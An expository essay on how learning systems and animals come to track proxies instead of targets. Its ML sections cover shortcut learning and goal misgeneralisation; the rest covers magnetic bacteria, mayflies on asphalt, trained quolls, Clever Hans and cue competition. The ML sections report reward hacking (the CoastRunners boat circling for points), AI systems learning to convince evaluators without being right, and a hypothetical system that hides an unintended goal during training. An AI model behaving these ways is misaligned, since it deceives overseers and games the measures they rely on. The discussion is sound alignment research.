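# Right for the wrong reason: learned representations and goals that fail in new environments

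## How a system can succeed by tracking the wrong thing

Learning systems improve because a *training signal*, meaning whatever selects or adjusts a system, separates their good performances from their bad ones. The signal is reproductive success for a population of animals, food for a laboratory rat, a count of errors for an image classifier, and usually the score for a program that plays video games. It depends on what the system does, so two systems that behave alike for different reasons receive the same signal. A system can therefore perform well all through training while following something that only happened to accompany what it should have followed. When circumstances change and the two no longer occur together, performance drops, either because the system can no longer cope or because it does the wrong task very well.

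Machine-learning researchers call versions of this error "spurious correlation", "shortcut learning" and "goal misgeneralisation". These terms overlap but differ in meaning, and an invented example with small numbers helps to distinguish them.

### A forager in two woods

Suppose a forager has to pick edible berries and leave the poisonous ones. Edibility is the *target*, meaning what the system is supposed to track or pursue because of its designer's intention or its biological function. The forager learns from 1,000 berries in one wood and earns a point for each berry it judges correctly. Nearly all the edible berries there are red and nearly all the poisonous ones are green, so colour matches edibility for 990 of the 1,000. Colour is a *proxy*, meaning something that accompanies the target in training and that a system can track or pursue instead.

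Judging by colour earns 990 points, or 99%. The forager could instead use a chemical test that responds to the poison itself, but the test is noisy and gets only 970 berries right, or 97%. So the rule that tracks the target scores worse. The *incentive*, the pressure a training signal puts on a system to track one thing rather than another, favours colour by 20 points.

Then the forager moves to a new wood, where colour agrees with edibility only half the time. This is a *distribution shift*, a change between training and later use in how often situations occur or which features go together. The colour rule now scores 50%, no better than chance, while the chemical test still scores 97%. Judging by colour was a *shortcut*, a rule based on a proxy that scores well on familiar data and fails when the proxy and the target no longer agree.

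A forager in the first wood would gain nothing by using both colour and the test. If the test errs equally often on berries of every kind, the two methods disagree on about 39 of the 1,000 training berries, and colour is right on about 30 of those. The best policy there is to trust colour whenever the two conflict, which amounts to ignoring the test. In the new wood, they conflict on about half of all berries, and the test is right on 97% of those.

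The outcome depends on the ten training berries whose colour was misleading. They are *distinguishing cases*, situations in which following the proxy and following the target lead to different behaviour. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define the opposite kind of situation for simulated environments, in which every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the target. Such a situation can never supply a signal against the proxy. They also prove that if distinguishing situations are rare enough, a learner can pursue the proxy throughout and still come close to the best attainable score. The colour rule errs on every distinguishing berry and no others, while the test errs on 3% of all berries, so training favours the test once more than 30 berries in 1,000 have a misleading colour.

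### What a good score leaves open

If colour instead matched edibility for all 1,000 berries and the chemical test were perfect, both rules would score 100%, and an observer could not tell from the training record which one the forager had learned. Testing the forager on new berries from the same wood would not help either, although engineers ordinarily validate a trained model this way, by holding back some examples from the same source and checking its score on those.

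D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the problem occurs in practice. They trained deep-learning models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's random starting point. The models did equally well on held-back data but performed differently from one another on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe what a model relies on. If the training data had simply favored the wrong solution, one would expect all the models to fail in the same way.

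Which rule a system learns therefore depends on chance and on *inductive bias*, a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit its experience equally well. For example, a forager with sharp eyes and a poor nose will probably learn to rely on colour even where smell would work just as well.

In the original berry example, by contrast, the proxy does predict better in training. D'Amour and colleagues treat this case separately and call it a structural failure. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues created a similar case from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so that shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. They then coloured the digits red or green so that colour matched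 the label in 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy in training but only 17.1% at test, far worse than guessing, because the link between colour and label had reversed. A network that saw only grey images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test. Someone choosing between the two on training accuracy would have picked the first.

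The forager came to rely on colour because it could read colour without error, while the chemical test was noisy. A system can also favour a proxy because it is easier to extract from the input, even when another feature would score better. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They generated artificial data with two features and set the two properties independently. In one setting the better feature was right 90% of the time and the poorer one 85%, but the poorer one was amplified 64-fold. Networks relied on the poorer feature more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models were relatively free of the bias. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured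 square, an image network also favoured the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable guide. A forager built like these networks might keep judging by colour well past the 30 misleading berries that should have changed its rule.

### Four different failures

A low score in the new wood has several possible causes, and telling them apart requires looking at what goes on inside the forager. A *representation* is an inner state that carries information about something and guides behaviour using that information. An example is a nerve cell that fires at the sight of a red berry and starts the reach towards it, though philosophers dispute whether such a cell represents redness or food. A *world model* is an internal account of the states and rules that produce what a system observes. A forager with a world model might hold that sunlight ripens berries, and that ripening both reddens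 them and breaks down the poison.

The simplest failure is *capability failure*, in which a skill breaks down in a new environment. For example, the forager comes home with nothing because the berries in the new wood hang on thorny branches.

The forager may instead have a false picture of the world. It still looks for edible berries and picks skillfully, but it assumes that red berries are ripe and harmless, and in this wood they grow on a different plant. If this forager gets a reliable chemical test, it will change what it picks.

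A forager that learned the wrong goal in the first wood, to seek redness, will keep picking red berries even after being told they are poisonous, because the warning has no bearing on that goal. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a proxy goal instead of the intended one.

Finally, the training signal may have rewarded the wrong thing from the start. If the trainer paid the forager by the weight of red berries, a forager who brings back red berries has learned exactly what the trainer taught. The fault was in the reward, before the forager moved to another wood.

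*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that showed both a loss of skill and what looks like a wrong goal. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it did not know at the start. During training, an expert player visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that instead. It steered capably around obstacles but collected repeated penalties, and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. The agent also received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to detect the mistake.

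This does not prove that the agent learned a wrong goal. An agent that still "aimed" at the right order, but had learned that partners are always reliable, might move in the same way. The visible penalties are weak evidence against this if training never gave the agent a reason to use them. Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by defining goal misgeneralisation without reference to an inner goal. Under their definition, the system has the capabilities for the intended task in the new setting (roughly, a little further tuning would bring out good performance), but its behaviour fits some other task. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding what it rewards, so a false picture of the environment would count as a capability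 problem. This is a useful rule of thumb for game-playing agents, but they concede that capabilities and goals are hard to separate in systems that only label inputs. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds that in real settings a wrong goal may itself lead to loss of skill, and it judged the evidence for goal misgeneralisation weak at the time.

The distinction matters because the repairs differ. An incompetent system should do better if it learns more about how the world responds to its actions. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if the system also judges outcomes by the wrong standard, the same improvement lets it plan more competently towards the wrong end.

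### A wrong reward, and a right one that was not enough

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known example of a training signal that rewarded the wrong thing. An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players understand the aim as finishing quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress round the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

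The agent went wrong in the same game it had trained on, so no distribution shift was involved. It was doing extremely well by the only measure it had ever received, which was points, the designers' chosen proxy for racing. A similar problem arises when people supply the signal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct, without making them correct more often.

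It is tempting to conclude that a careful enough reward would prevent wrong goals altogether. It would not, and Shah and colleagues give a toy case that shows why. An assistant learns to book flights for a woman called Alice by watching her choose. It gives each flight a score,

score = *a* × cost + *b* × stops + *c* × night,

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and it searches for weights *a*, *b* and *c* that reproduce her choices. Alice dislikes all three things, with true weights of −1, −5 and −3. On the first occasion she takes a non-stop night flight costing 7 units. The alternatives are a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. By her weights the three score −10, −12 and −13, so she has chosen correctly. On the second occasion she again pays more for a non-stop flight at night.

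The weights 1, −5 and 2 describe someone who likes expensive flights and flying at night. They give the first three flights scores of 9, 1 and 3, so the same flight ranks first. They also fit the second choice. An assistant that happens to learn these weights has a perfect training record, but given a new list of flights, it books the one Alice would like least.

Alice made no mistake in teaching the flight assistant. Both of her choices depended on the number of stops, so her feedback didn't show how much weight to give cost or night flying. A reward can be correct in every situation that arises in training and still leave the right behavior in other situations unspecified. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same distinction, attributing failures like the boat's to an incorrect specification and failures like the flight assistant's to an underspecified one,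 and notes that the two can combine.

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a more troubling version that is still hypothetical. In it, a system pursues an unintended goal but is capable enough to know that its trainers will penalise bad behaviour. During training it would act exactly as the intended system does, so a reward that depends only on behaviour could not distinguish the two.

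### Questions to ask of a case

To diagnose a failure, one has to find out what the training signal rewarded, which may differ from what the designer intended. One also needs to know what the system tracked, and what changed in its surroundings so that this no longer matched the target. A drop in the score is weak evidence, since all four failures can produce one. A controlled comparison is much better. For example, an experimenter can paint a poisonous berry red, leave everything else about it unchanged, and see whether the forager picks it. The repair that works can also help to identify the fault. If a reliable chemical test is enough to change the forager's picking, the fault was in how it represented the world. If it keeps gathering red berries until the trainer adds many misleading ones to its training, a wrong goal becomes the more likely explanation, though a persistent habit of ignoring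 the test would look much the same.

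## Magnetic bacteria and mayflies that follow a cue into harm

A population can come to rely on a proxy without any of its members learning anything. Individuals that inherit a useful response leave more offspring than the others, and after enough generations almost the whole population responds that way. An organism that meets a misleading cue may die from responding to it, without any earlier experience that could have warned it.

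### Bacteria that steer by the Earth's field

Magnetotactic bacteria live in fresh water and in the sea, and grow chains of tiny magnetic crystals inside their cells. The chain lines the cell up with the Earth's magnetic field like a compass needle, and the cell swims along the field by rotating its whip-like flagella. These bacteria do best where oxygen is scarce, often in the top few centimetres of mud. *South-Seeking Magnetic Bacteria* (Kirschvink, 1980) gives the standard account of how the alignment helps them. If a disturbance lifts bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere out of the mud into oxygen-rich water, they swim towards magnetic north. The field there also points downwards, so following it takes them back to the mud.

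The bacteria's target is oxygen-poor water, and the direction of the magnetic field is their proxy for it. In the Southern Hemisphere the field slopes the other way, so a cell has to swim south to go down. If selection favoured the response because it leads down, southern bacteria should seek south. Kirschvink tested this in November 1979 by sampling mud at five places in south-eastern Australia. He found south-seeking bacteria at four of them and no naturally north-seeking bacteria at any of the five.

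A bacterium carried from one hemisphere to the other should swim up towards the oxygen that harms it. The philosopher Fred Dretske made this imagined journey a standard example in the 1980s. Mao, Egli and colleagues (2014), in *Magneto-Chemotaxis in Sediment*, simulated the move in beakers of mud from Lake Chiemsee in Germany. They first used a very short magnetic pulse to reverse the magnetism of about half the cells in the upper layer, so that each beaker held two groups of bacteria that differed only in their magnetic polarity. Then they used electric coils to produce an upward-pointing field like that of the Southern Hemisphere. After 14 days the reversed cells had kept up their numbers, while the researchers could hardly find any ordinary northern cells, though they did not publish those counts. When they turned the field downwards again, the reversed cells of the rod-shaped species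 *Magnetobacterium bavaricum* declined markedly within a week, and the reversed cocci, which are small round cells, practically died out. Since the direction of the field determined which group declined, neither the pulse nor life in a beaker can explain the difference.

In a longer experiment, Mao and colleagues kept an aquarium of the same mud under three magnetic fields in turn. It held 279 million cocci per square metre in the natural field and 262 million when coils cancelled the field, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the coils reversed a vertical field every 24 hours, the count fell to 13 million. Losing the cue therefore made little difference to cocci already at the right depth, but a cue that was wrong half the time greatly reduced their numbers. The alternating field was also nearly three times as strong as the natural one, which may have contributed to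 the drop. Cocci that the researchers had buried too deep did need a field to follow, and vanished within two weeks without one.

### What the textbook story leaves out

These bacteria sense oxygen as well as the magnetic field, so "swim north to go down" describes only part of their behaviour. *Magnetotactic advantage in stable sediment by long-term observations of magnetotactic bacteria* distinguishes two ways of combining the senses. Some bacteria, called axial, compare the current oxygen level with the level a moment ago and turn round if it is rising. The field gives them a line to swim along, and it doesn't matter which end points down. Others, called polar, have an upper and a lower oxygen threshold. Above the upper one they swim steadily in one direction along the field, and they turn back only after the oxygen has dropped below the lower one. *Directional matching of swimming polarity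 provides a competitive advantage during bacterial magneto-aerotaxis* (Weigel and Pfeiffer, 2026) describes earlier experiments on *Magnetospirillum gryphiswaldense*, a species that researchers can grow and genetically alter in the laboratory. In a drop of water without oxygen, the cells gathered on one side, and as soon as oxygen returned they swam to the other. *A Two-Protein Chemoreceptor Complex Regulates Oxygen Thresholds in Bacterial Magneto-Aerotaxis* (2025) traces such thresholds to two proteins that work together.

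A polar bacterium in the wrong hemisphere therefore measures oxygen correctly and starts to leave when it should, but its compass sends it the wrong way.

Bacteria from a pond in Massachusetts are harder to reconcile with the standard account. *South-Seeking Magnetotactic Bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere* (Simmons, Bazylinski and Edwards, 2006) describes a chain-forming bacterium there, nicknamed the "barbell". More than 90% of its cells swam south in the usual laboratory test, while north-seeking bacteria lived in the same layer of water. The researchers found such dense south-seeking populations only once, in July 2004, but they still found a minority of south-seekers when they surveyed the pond the following year. South-seekers made up 12% of the magnetic bacteria on average in the less chemically reducing water, with large differences between samples, and 1.3% in the more reducing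 water, where oxygen is normally scarcer.

If those cells also swam south in the pond, they would leave the conditions they need. Simmons and colleagues doubted the test because it exposes a drop of water to air, and bacteria in the middle of a layered pond rarely if ever meet that much oxygen. Their behaviour in the drop may be a response to an unfamiliar environment, and so poor evidence of what they do in the pond.

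Weigel and Pfeiffer measured how much a mismatched compass harms a bacterium's ability to find the right oxygen level. They grew *M. gryphiswaldense* for at least ten generations in tubes where oxygen fell off with depth, with an artificial magnetic field pointing either down or up. They then put the cells in glass capillaries with oxygen entering from one end, where the bacteria collect in a band at the oxygen level that suits them. If the field pointed the opposite way from the one they had grown in, the band was 70 to 75% fainter at its peak. A mutant that cannot make the magnetic crystals did about as well as normal cells with the right polarity and clearly better than normal cells with the wrong one. In a still capillary, oxygen sensing alone was good enough, so even a correct compass brought no visible benefit. Weigel and Pfeiffer suggest that the benefit may be larger in mud, where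 particles get in the way, and what happened to the buried cocci supports this.

A population of this species adapts to whichever magnetic field it grows in within about ten generations, or several days. Some cells always keep the opposite polarity. In the Chiemsee mud they numbered fewer than one in a thousand, and Mao and colleagues think these rare cells allow magnetotactic bacteria to survive when the Earth's field reverses, as it has done many times. Weigel and Pfeiffer leave open whether selection merely favours these cells or whether individual cells can also switch polarity. If they can, this popular example of a fixed, inherited response is more flexible than it appears.

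Some bacteria can move against the direction set by the magnetic field. Mao and colleagues buried *M. bavaricum* under 25 millimetres of extra mud in a magnetic field that should have sent the cells deeper. Within four days some of them had climbed about 12 millimetres, which the cocci could not do.

### What the bacterium and the frog represent

Suppose a bacterium from the Northern Hemisphere is moved to Australian water, swims upwards and dies. Whether it made a mistake depends on what the alignment of its magnetic crystals represents. If the alignment represents the direction of the local magnetic field, it was accurate throughout, but if it represents the way to oxygen-poor water, it was wrong as soon as the bacterium arrived.

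Frogs raise the same question. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are mostly flies, but it will also snap at lead pellets. Cells in its visual system fire in both cases. They might represent the cue (a small, dark, moving thing), the benefit (food), or the fly, which is usually both. Philosophers have developed rival theories of mental content that disagree about which it is.

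Dretske held that one thing indicates another if it varies reliably with it, and that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. In the bacterium's home pond, its crystals indicate both the direction of the field and the direction of oxygen-poor water, and either could be their function. Dretske thought nothing settled which it was in so simple a creature, since one can always say that the crystals' function is only to indicate the field's direction and that they did so correctly. He argued that error becomes possible in animals that can learn new signs of the same thing. If a dog has learned to expect food from a smell, a sound and the sight of a bowl, and could learn other signs, no single cue is present every time, but all of them indicate food.

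Ruth Millikan gave a definite answer to what a state represents by looking at the part of the system that uses it. On her theory, the state's content is whatever had to be true for that part to do its job in the way that explains why the mechanism survived. Swimming along the field helped a bacterium's ancestors when it took them to water with little oxygen, and snapping helped a frog's ancestors when it brought them food. So the displaced bacterium and the frog that snaps at lead both misrepresent their surroundings.

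Karen Neander focused on the mechanism that produces the representation. The frog's visual cells fire because something is small, dark and moving, whether or not it is nutritious. Neander concluded that the cells represent those visible features, which is also how a neuroscientist would describe them. On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly, even though it swallows something useless. The frog would misrepresent only if its visual system malfunctioned, for instance if damaged cells fired when nothing was there. The same reasoning suggests that the bacterium's crystals represent the magnetic field, and that they represent it correctly in Australia too.

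Nicholas Shea begins with a task that selection or learning has shaped a system to perform. A state usually correlates with many things, and its content is set by the correlation that best explains how the system performs the task. The frog's task is to feed itself, and the state's correlation with edible prey explains the frog's success more directly than its correlation with darkness. This puts Shea nearer to Millikan and lets him say that the frog is wrong about the pellet. He also expects a system that represents things to reach its result reliably from varied starting points, and it is doubtful whether a cell with a built-in magnet does this.

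Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection cannot fix what a state represents in the way these theories require. Where every small dark moving thing is a fly, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at small dark moving things eat the same meals and leave the same number of young. Since no case in their history distinguishes the two targets, that history cannot show which one the frog's state was "for". A defender can correctly reply that darkness and edibility have different effects, since darkness fires the cells and edibility keeps the frog alive. But this reply does not resolve the disagreement between Neander and Millikan over which end of the causal chain fixes the content, and no further experiment on frogs would resolve it.

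Fodor also thought that people, unlike frogs, can discover their mistakes. Macbeth may be startled by an imaginary dagger, but he can find out that it is not there, whereas the frog has no means of telling a fly from a pellet. Bielecka and Miłkowski argue in *Representationalism and Rationality* that an animal that learns from its mistakes must have at least a rudimentary representation, because its growing success is best explained by its picture of the world becoming more accurate. Simple tracking, such as swimming along a chemical gradient, may need no representation at all. By this standard, the cocci that died in the reversed field probably represented nothing. *M. bavaricum* is harder to classify because it can override its compass, but nobody has shown that it registers the compass as mistaken.

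Millikan's and Shea's accounts allow us to call the frog wrong, Neander's usually does not, and Dretske's would do so only if the frog had learned its response. Biologists can make much progress without choosing between these accounts, by establishing which feature an animal responds to and which feature made the response useful.

### Mayflies on asphalt

Mayflies spend most of their lives in water as nymphs, then have a very short time as flying adults to mate and lay eggs. They normally lay only on water, but near streams in Hungary several species also swarm over dry asphalt roads and lay there. A female's packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and on asphalt all of them die. Entomologists had assumed that roads served as landmarks for the swarm, or that wet roads shone like water, but neither idea explains why females lay eggs on dry roads.

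Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, suspected that polarised light attracts mayflies to the roads. Light usually vibrates at every angle across its direction of travel, but light reflected off a smooth, level surface vibrates mostly horizontally. Many water insects find water by detecting this horizontal polarisation. In May and June of 1996 and 1997, the researchers worked on an asphalt road that runs one to five metres from a mountain creek near Budapest. They laid one-by-two-metre sheets of different materials on the road and changed the sheets' positions at random. Around sunset they counted the mayflies that landed on a patch 10 centimetres square in 30 seconds, and they repeated the count through the evening.

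In 14 such counts on 23 May 1996, the species *Rhithrogena semicolorata* landed 530 times on shiny black plastic, 10 times on shiny white plastic and 4 times on aluminium foil. At the height of the swarm, 166 mayflies landed on the black patch in half a minute. The larger *Epeorus silvicola* also favoured black plastic, with 117 landings over eight counts, compared with 2 on white plastic and none on foil.

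The black sheet is dark as well as polarising, so the researchers added black cloths. The table covers *R. semicolorata* on three evenings. Its last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the number of landings on each surface per 100 landings on black plastic at the same times.

| Surface | Brightness (foil = 100) | Degree of polarisation | Landings per 100 on black plastic |
|---|---|---|---|
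| Shiny black plastic | 23 | 55% | 100 |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 18 | 15% | 17.5 |
| Matt black cloth | 24 | 9% | 4.5 |
| Shiny white plastic | 98 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Matt white cloth | 100 | 3% | 0.6 |
| Aluminium foil | 100 | 3% | 1.4 |

Matt black cloth is about as dark as the black plastic, yet it attracted almost no mayflies. Landings matched polarisation much more closely than brightness. Smell and temperature are unlikely explanations, since the black and white plastics were the same material and all the sheets were equally warm.

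When Kriska and colleagues slowly carried the black sheet along, keeping it level, the mayflies followed it. When they held it upright, which turns the polarisation vertical, the mayflies ignored it, although it was just as black and shiny. Mayflies netted over the plastic and released on other materials flew back to it, while those released on a second black sheet carried on mating and laying eggs. After the swarming ended, mayflies rested on every kind of sheet in similar numbers, so the preference for the black sheet was specific to mating and egg-laying.

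The counts are limited because they come from one stretch of one creek, and successive counts on one evening sample the same swarm. They also compare the sheets only with one another, not the road with the water. The researchers base their claim that asphalt can attract mayflies more than a real creek does on their observations and optical measurements. On a creek, ripples scatter the angle of polarisation, and light coming back up through the water weakens the polarisation. Asphalt is opaque and still, and the dry road polarised 31% of the light it reflected. The road also lay under open sky, which mayflies need for mating, while trees covered much of the creek.

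Water insects sometimes land on the wrong surface, find it unsuitable and leave. Kriska and colleagues never saw these mayflies do so, and suggest that the visual signal was strong enough to suppress whatever the other senses detected. A mayfly standing on dry tar presumably has some evidence that it is not on water, but its ancestors had little need to use such evidence.

### When a reliable cue stops paying

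Whether to respond to a cue depends on how often it is right and on what each kind of outcome is worth. Responding pays, compared with doing nothing, when

P(good given cue) × benefit > P(bad given cue) × cost.

Suppose a correct response brings a benefit of 1 and a mistaken one does a harm of 5. In the old environment the cue is right 95% of the time, so the average net benefit is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.7, and a population that always responds will do well. Then the environment changes and the cue is right only 40% of the time. The average for the same habit is now 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 5 = −2.6. An animal that could track the change would stop responding once the cue was right less than five times in six (about 83%), but an animal with an inherited response keeps responding.

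How much damage a change does depends heavily on how harmful a mistake is. If the loss from a mistake were 0.5 instead of 5, responding would still gain 0.1 on average in the new environment, and selection would not favour losing the habit. The alternatives also matter, because a mayfly that rejects a surface may find a better one. The value of looking further therefore belongs on the right-hand side of the rule. That value is high if a creek is a few metres away, but if the mayfly can't reach water before it dies, the value is close to zero and even a doubtful surface is worth trying.

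Biologists call this kind of failure an evolutionary trap. Martin Schlaepfer, Michael Runge and Paul Sherman defined it in 2002 as a case where a sudden change in the environment leads an animal to make a choice that would once have served it well but now harms it, although better choices are still available. Turtle hatchlings are in such a trap when they crawl inland towards beachfront lamps instead of out to sea. If the choice concerns where to live or breed, it is an ecological trap. This can arise because the cue has become more attractive, the place has become worse, or both. Bruce Robertson and Richard Hutto proposed in 2006 that anyone claiming to have found an ecological trap should show that animals like the bad habitat at least as much as the good one, and that those who choose it survive or reproduce less well. The asphalt road clearly meets the second requirement, but the evidence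 for the first is weaker because researchers in the Hungarian study did not count the females that laid on the creek at the same time.

A trap of this kind can attract an animal more strongly than the real thing. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, found that herring gull chicks peck more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of their parent's head, and that oystercatchers prefer to sit on an egg far larger than their own. These exaggerated signals became known as supernormal stimuli. Kriska and colleagues apply the term to asphalt, but black plastic seems to be an even stronger stimulus. A few square metres of it drew all the mayflies swarming over the road for tens of metres around.

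Selection could have left mayflies preferring plastic sheeting to water because it acted only on their responses to surfaces they met. If no natural surface polarised light more strongly than good water did, then mayflies following the rule "the more polarised the better" would have laid their eggs in the same places as mayflies following the rule "polarised as much as water". The first rule may be easier for a nervous system to carry out. The two rules lead to different choices when mayflies meet plastic sheeting, which polarises light more strongly than water does, but plastic sheeting arrived only recently.

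A female mayfly has little chance to learn from the mistake because she dies soon after laying and never finds out what happened to her eggs. The population could adapt if some females inherit a weaker attraction to roads and leave more young, but that would take many generations. Resurfacing roads near streams would be quicker. The mayflies ignored patches of pale or rough asphalt, so a lighter, rougher surface should remove most of the false signal.

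### Teaching quolls to avoid cane toads

People can sometimes teach an animal to avoid a danger it did not evolve to avoid. The northern quoll, a marsupial predator smaller than a cat, eats frogs and other small animals in northern Australia. Australia has no native toads, so the quoll's ancestors could safely treat anything froglike as food. After people introduced the poisonous cane toad in 1935 and it spread across the north, quoll populations collapsed. A quoll could in principle learn from experience to leave toads alone, but a large toad carries enough poison to kill it the first time it tries to eat one.

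In work published in 2010, Stephanie O'Donnell, Jonathan Webb and Richard Shine therefore gave captive quolls toads that they could survive eating. They used small dead toads, which contain little poison, and added a chemical that causes nausea. Many mammals avoid a food after it makes them sick once, and the trained quolls became much less willing to attack live toads. After release into toad country, they survived longer than untrained quolls.

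The effect can outlast the first weeks. Parentage tests at a release site later identified descendants of trained females, so at least some of those females had bred and their young had survived among toads. The tests could not show whether the young had copied their mothers, learned from their own encounters with small toads, or inherited some caution. A later release in Kakadu National Park gave a clearer comparison because it included both trained and untrained quolls from an island without toads or dingoes. Toads killed nearly all the untrained quolls within days. The trained ones lived longer and some mated, but dingoes then killed many of them. The quolls had also received brief training about predators, which worked much less well than the toad training.

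## Clever Hans and the choice between cues

The quolls learned to avoid toads, as their trainers had intended, but an animal can also give right answers for years after learning something different. The most famous example is Hans, a horse that lived in Berlin at the start of the twentieth century. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, taught him like a schoolchild, with wooden pins, a counting frame and number cards. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot. He seemed able to add and multiply, spell words, recognise musical notes and give the day of the week for a date.

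Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made a trick seem unlikely. In September 1904 thirteen men, among them a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, watched von Osten closely and detected no familiar kind of signal. Carl Stumpf, head of Berlin's Psychological Institute, then organised a longer investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments that autumn. Pfungst published the results in German in 1907, and they appeared in English as *Clever Hans* (1911).

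### How Pfungst found the cue

Pfungst first asked Hans questions to which nobody present knew the answer. He showed Hans number cards that nobody else could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Pfungst then compared the results with tests in which the questioner knew the answer.

| Task | Right when the questioner knew | Right when the questioner did not |
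|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers on cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 100% of 14 | 0% of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 94% of 31 | 10% of 31 |

The bystanders also had to be ignorant of the answers. Hans was asked the day of the week for 14 dates and got four right, and his groom, who was standing nearby, knew the answers to exactly those four.

Hans was evidently getting help from people. To find out whether he needed to see them, Pfungst fitted him with blinders 15 centimetres square. Hans answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when the questioner was certainly out of sight, and 89% of 56 when the questioner was in view. Pfungst counted 11 further tests separately, because Hans strained so hard to see round the blinders that Pfungst could not tell whether he had succeeded. In tests with smaller blinders, which von Osten had supplied, 39 of 108 trials were doubtful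 in this way, and Hans was right in 72% of those 39. Adding them to the 25 trials in which he certainly saw nothing would give a success rate of about 53% "without sight". Von Osten did classify the doubtful trials this way, which would have led him to conclude that Hans didn't need to see anyone.

Pfungst worked out what the horse was looking at by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began tapping. When he reached the right number, they relaxed, their heads jerked upwards a little, and he stopped. Pfungst later estimated that von Osten's head moved by no more than a fifth of a millimetre. Hans became less accurate with distance, as one would expect with a visual cue. He responded accurately up to three and a half metres from the questioner, was right only a third of the time at four to four and a half metres, and was never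 right beyond that. Von Osten helped with most of these tests, believing that they were about hearing.

Blinders might have upset the horse, and the head movement might have been a reaction to Hans stopping. To address both possibilities, Pfungst made the movements on purpose. If he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until 20, Hans tapped 20. If he asked for 3 plus 4 and did not move until 14, Hans tapped 14. He could also start the horse tapping by leaning forward to write a note, without asking anything.

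In the laboratory, Pfungst played the horse's role. He asked 25 people to think hard of a number while he tapped with his hand, and he stopped when he saw a signal. All but two of them made the same kind of small involuntary movement, and none discovered what he was watching for. This explains why Hans could answer strangers. Replacing von Osten with another questioner was a weak test of whether the horse could count, because nearly every replacement supplied the same proxy.

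### Why Hans learned to watch people

Hans was on short rations, and his training signal was the bread and carrots that von Osten gave him when he stopped at the right number. Von Osten also straightened up at that moment. In Pfungst's reconstruction of the lessons, the pins, balls and spoken numbers changed from one problem to the next, while the movement at the end stayed the same. A horse that followed this movement could answer questions about arithmetic, music and the calendar with a single rule, and would have earned no more food by also learning arithmetic.

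Pfungst also thought that the cue had become smaller as the lessons went on. Von Osten was less tense once Hans began to succeed, so his movements shrank, and the horse learned to respond to smaller and smaller ones. After the tests with blinders, when Hans had to get back into practice, von Osten's movements became somewhat larger again.

Hans was often wrong by one, as a child who miscounts might be, because the questioner's concentration lapsed too early or too late. He had more trouble with large numbers because people find it hard to concentrate through a long count. Both kinds of mistake encouraged his owner to believe that Hans was counting.

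Stumpf overestimated how strongly the failure of four years of patient teaching supported the old view that animals such as horses cannot think in concepts. The lessons never rewarded counting over watching, so even a horse that could count would have had little incentive to do it.

### When one cue crowds out another

Hans ignored cues that were hard to use, but animals also neglect perfectly reliable cues that they could easily learn if each were presented alone. Pavlov, the Russian physiologist known for teaching dogs to salivate at a signal, described this in his lectures of 1927. After dogs learned to salivate at a touch on the skin combined with cold, touch alone made them salivate, but cold alone had hardly any effect. *Cue Competition & Extinction Effects* explains that in this effect, called overshadowing, the more noticeable cue in a pair gains more strength than the other, although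 both are present on every trial.

An animal can also fail to learn a cue because it met the cue too late. In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1967), Kamin describes experiments on rats that had learned to press a bar for food. If a noise or a light regularly comes before an electric shock, a rat learns to press less while the signal is on. Kamin measured this by dividing the number of presses during the signal by the total during the signal and an equally long period just before it. A ratio of 0.5 means the signal has no effect, and 0 means the rat stops pressing during the signal.

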